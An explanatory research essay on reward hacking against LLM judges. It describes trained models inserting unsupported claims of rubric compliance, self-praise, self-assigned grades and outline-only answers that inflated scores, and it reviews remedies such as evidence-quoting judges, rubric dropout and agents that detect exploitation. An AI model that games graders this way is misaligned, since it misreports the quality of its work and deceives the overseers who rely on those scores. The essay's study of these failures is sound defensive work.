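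The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The average score of all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Unflagged answers kept their scores, so the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 on average.

Part of that fall could come from a stricter judge marking down real content too. The comparison method's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this doesn't rule out that explanation because only 1.7% of its answers had been flagged. A separate evaluation, in which another judge applied strict instructions to every answer, provides better evidence. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.815 there after imitation and reinforcement learning and 0.829 with the comparison method, so strict grading doesn't halve scores by itself. The 0.815 also suggests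 that the imitation method doesn't always go this wrong, though that score may come from an earlier point in training.

The claims also made the ratings less informative. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric score provided no basis for favoring the best one in training.

This is strong evidence that one judge with one prompt could be exploited. It is weaker evidence for numeric anchoring, because the judge made yes-or-no decisions and the claims did not centre on a grade such as 9 out of 10. The judge may have treated the claims as evidence that the content was there. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary only the number in a self-assigned grade.

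The model could produce such claims even though it never saw the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that it learned them from the larger model's answers and that the judge's high scores reinforced them. In another run, they removed the instruction to maximize the score. Many answers then became outlines with instructions to provide an example or discuss a topic, but without the example or discussion itself. After 896 steps, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite an earlier observation that models wrote long self-evaluations that misled rubric graders.

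### A weaker draft in view

A system can also show its first attempt before the final answer. The draft might raise the score through contrast, or because raters give credit for visible improvement. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025) as one of 12 possible biases in six LLM judges. A model answered 500 questions from collections about common sense, truthfulness and topics people ask about online, then polished each answer. Each judge scored the polished answer alone and again with the conversation containing the draft and the request to improve it.

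| Judge | Polished answer alone | With the draft in view | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 72B | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

Ye and colleagues write that refined answers consistently got higher scores. But showing the draft alongside the refined answer raised scores for only four of the six judges, and the average difference across all six is about zero. In their worked example, GPT-4o gives the draft 6, the refined answer 7, and the refined answer 8 when the draft is also shown. GPT-4o's average score fell when the draft was shown, so the example is not typical of that judge.

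The polished text was the same in both conditions, so any shift is unrelated to its quality. But the shift isn't consistent across judges, and the increases of 0.09 to 0.17 points would affect only answers close to a threshold. They may also be partly noise. If the two scores for an answer differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference over 500 answers has a standard error of about 0.045, so the smallest increase is about two standard errors. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the weak draft from the effect of the mere fact that a revision took place, which slightly lowered GPT-4.1's score in Kapetanovic and colleagues' test.

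Developers would rarely catch such influences by reading the judge's explanations, according to *The Silent Judge* by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani. They built 100 pairs of answers from each of two collections, one of long explanations and one of creative writing, and attached labels for date and source. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old. They ranked answers attributed to an expert highest, followed by those attributed to an ordinary person and then those attributed to a language model. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels and gave reasons about content instead.

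There is less evidence on references and rubrics that a system writes itself. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) report in *C2* that poor rubrics written by one model can mislead another model that uses them to judge answers. They do not show that a system learns to write rubrics that favour its own answers. Testing this would require training a system on scores from its own rubrics, then grading its answers with rubrics from someone else.

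### No direct test on people

No published experiment appears to have had human raters score the same AI answer with and without a grade the AI gave itself, or with and without a weaker draft. Ye and colleagues used people only to check that their edits to the texts had worked.

In Oezcelik and Tolksdorf's study, the experimenter supplied the high suggested ratings that swayed participants. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants put too much trust in verdicts from an assistant that was helping them rate. People may discount praise, or even penalize it as boasting, when they know it comes from whoever produced the work being rated.

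A direct test would be fairly cheap. Sixty raters could each score 30 answers, of which 10 have a self-assigned grade of 9 out of 10, 10 have a grade of 5, and 10 have none, with the assignment of grades to answers varying from rater to rater. Each rater would see all three conditions, so differences in leniency would cancel out. If the noise in a rating has a variance of 0.5 and the analysis adjusts for the quality of each answer, the estimated shift would have a standard error of about 0.04, small enough to detect a shift of 0.15 points. The grade of 5 supplies the low anchor that the chatbot experiment lacked. If both grades raised ratings, raters would probably be rewarding answers for including a self-assessment, whatever the grade.

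### How training could find a cue by accident

An AI system can benefit from anchoring without any knowledge of it. A model's answers vary during training, and a few will happen to include a self-assessment. If these score slightly higher, training makes self-assessments a little more common, so the next round has more of them to reinforce.

In the simplest model, the system adds a cue with probability p, and the cue raises the score by b. Basic reinforcement learning then strengthens the tendency at each step in proportion to

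p × (1 − p) × b

For the same b, the push is about 25 times stronger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01, so a rare cue should spread slowly for a long time and then quickly. When training compares eight answers to the same question, as in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, a cue used in 1% of answers appears in only about 8% of the groups, and the rest give no information about it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern. They planted a known bias in the reward by adding a 0.5-point bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They then trained a small Qwen model on two tasks, with one feature per run. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began.

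| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | Health questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| A rigid format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |

Self-praise took longest to emerge in both tasks. The researchers attribute this to how often each feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise in a successful answer were 0.53 to 0.57 times the odds in an unsuccessful one, so rewarding good answers initially discouraged it. Once exploitation began, self-praise spread quickly and did lasting damage. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The researchers chose the bonus, so the experiment shows how training finds a cue that a judge rewards, but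 it doesn't measure how often judges reward such cues.

Noise in the scores makes an AI system less likely to discover by accident a cue that raises its ratings, though it doesn't rule this out. Suppose a cue adds 0.1 points and appears in 1% of a batch of 4,096 answers, or about 41 answers. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of those 41 has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than the cue's effect. Over 100 batches the error falls to 0.016, and the effect becomes clear. Noise therefore only delays discovery when an LLM judge can score hundreds of thousands of answers. It may prevent discovery with human raters, because a developer who collects 10,000 ratings would have only 100 for answers with the cue, and the standard error would be 0.1, as large as the effect.

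A human rater who has read 40 answers that grade themselves 10 out of 10 will probably stop taking the grade seriously. An LLM judge that scores each answer in a separate call can't learn to discount the grades from repetition.

The remaining reply is that training may find simpler biases first. The survey's account of Mahmoud and colleagues' work suggests that these include preferences for length and the number of claims, and the planted word preferences emerged hundreds of steps before self-praise. But each run had only one planted feature, so the experiment can't show whether finding one bias keeps training from finding others. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, unsupported claims of success became common even though the judge could also have rewarded length.

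### Remedies when the system chooses the cue

Randomizing the order of items does not help, because the cue is part of the answer. Adding raters or standardizing scores does not remove a shift that raters share and that favours one system. Hiding the rubric from the system isn't enough either, since the model that produced claims of compliance had never seen it.

Varying the criteria probably helps only in part. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, a method that leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that a system never trains twice on the same rubric. This should make it harder for the system to fit the wording of particular criteria. But a general claim that the answer is complete and correct would work equally well with any subset.

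Rules against particular cues can work if the designers know which cues to forbid. Kimi describes training its K2 model to act as its own critic, using rubrics, on tasks without checkable answers. According to DigitalOcean, the critic's rules prohibit opening praise and justification. Such rules would cover many self-assigned grades, but they might not have covered Wang, Shi and colleagues' outlines, which contained instructions rather than praise.

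Requiring evidence is more general, because a judge that has to find supporting text can't accept a claim of success instead. In the regrading of the science answers, the new instructions lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and an automatic check of the quotations lowered it slightly further, to 0.404. But the instructions also named the cue, so the result doesn't show that asking for quotations alone would have been enough.

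The evaluator can also keep the cue away from the judge. *Taming Variability* (2025) describes a grading setup for short factual answers in which the judge sees only the first sentence or the final-answer field, cut to 16 tokens (roughly a dozen words). In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), when a program can check a criterion, the judge only extracts the relevant value from the answer, and a separate tool scores it. Both methods leave little room for a draft or a self-assessment to affect the score. They don't suit essays or advice, because the judge has to read the whole answer and a statement of uncertainty may improve it. For these, the evaluator can remove drafts, since they aren't part of the final answer, and score the accuracy of stated confidence separately.

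Some cues will be unknown in advance, so developers also need to look for changes during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late answers and reports when exploitation began. Its best version detected all six cases and misjudged the starting point by an average of 20 steps, while monitors that examined one step at a time missed three. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test didn't measure false alarms. Once the agent names a suspected cue, the developer can have separate raters score a sample of answers with and without that cue. If the scores barely change, using the cue may be harmless, but if they change a lot, the developer can revise the judge's instructions before training continues.
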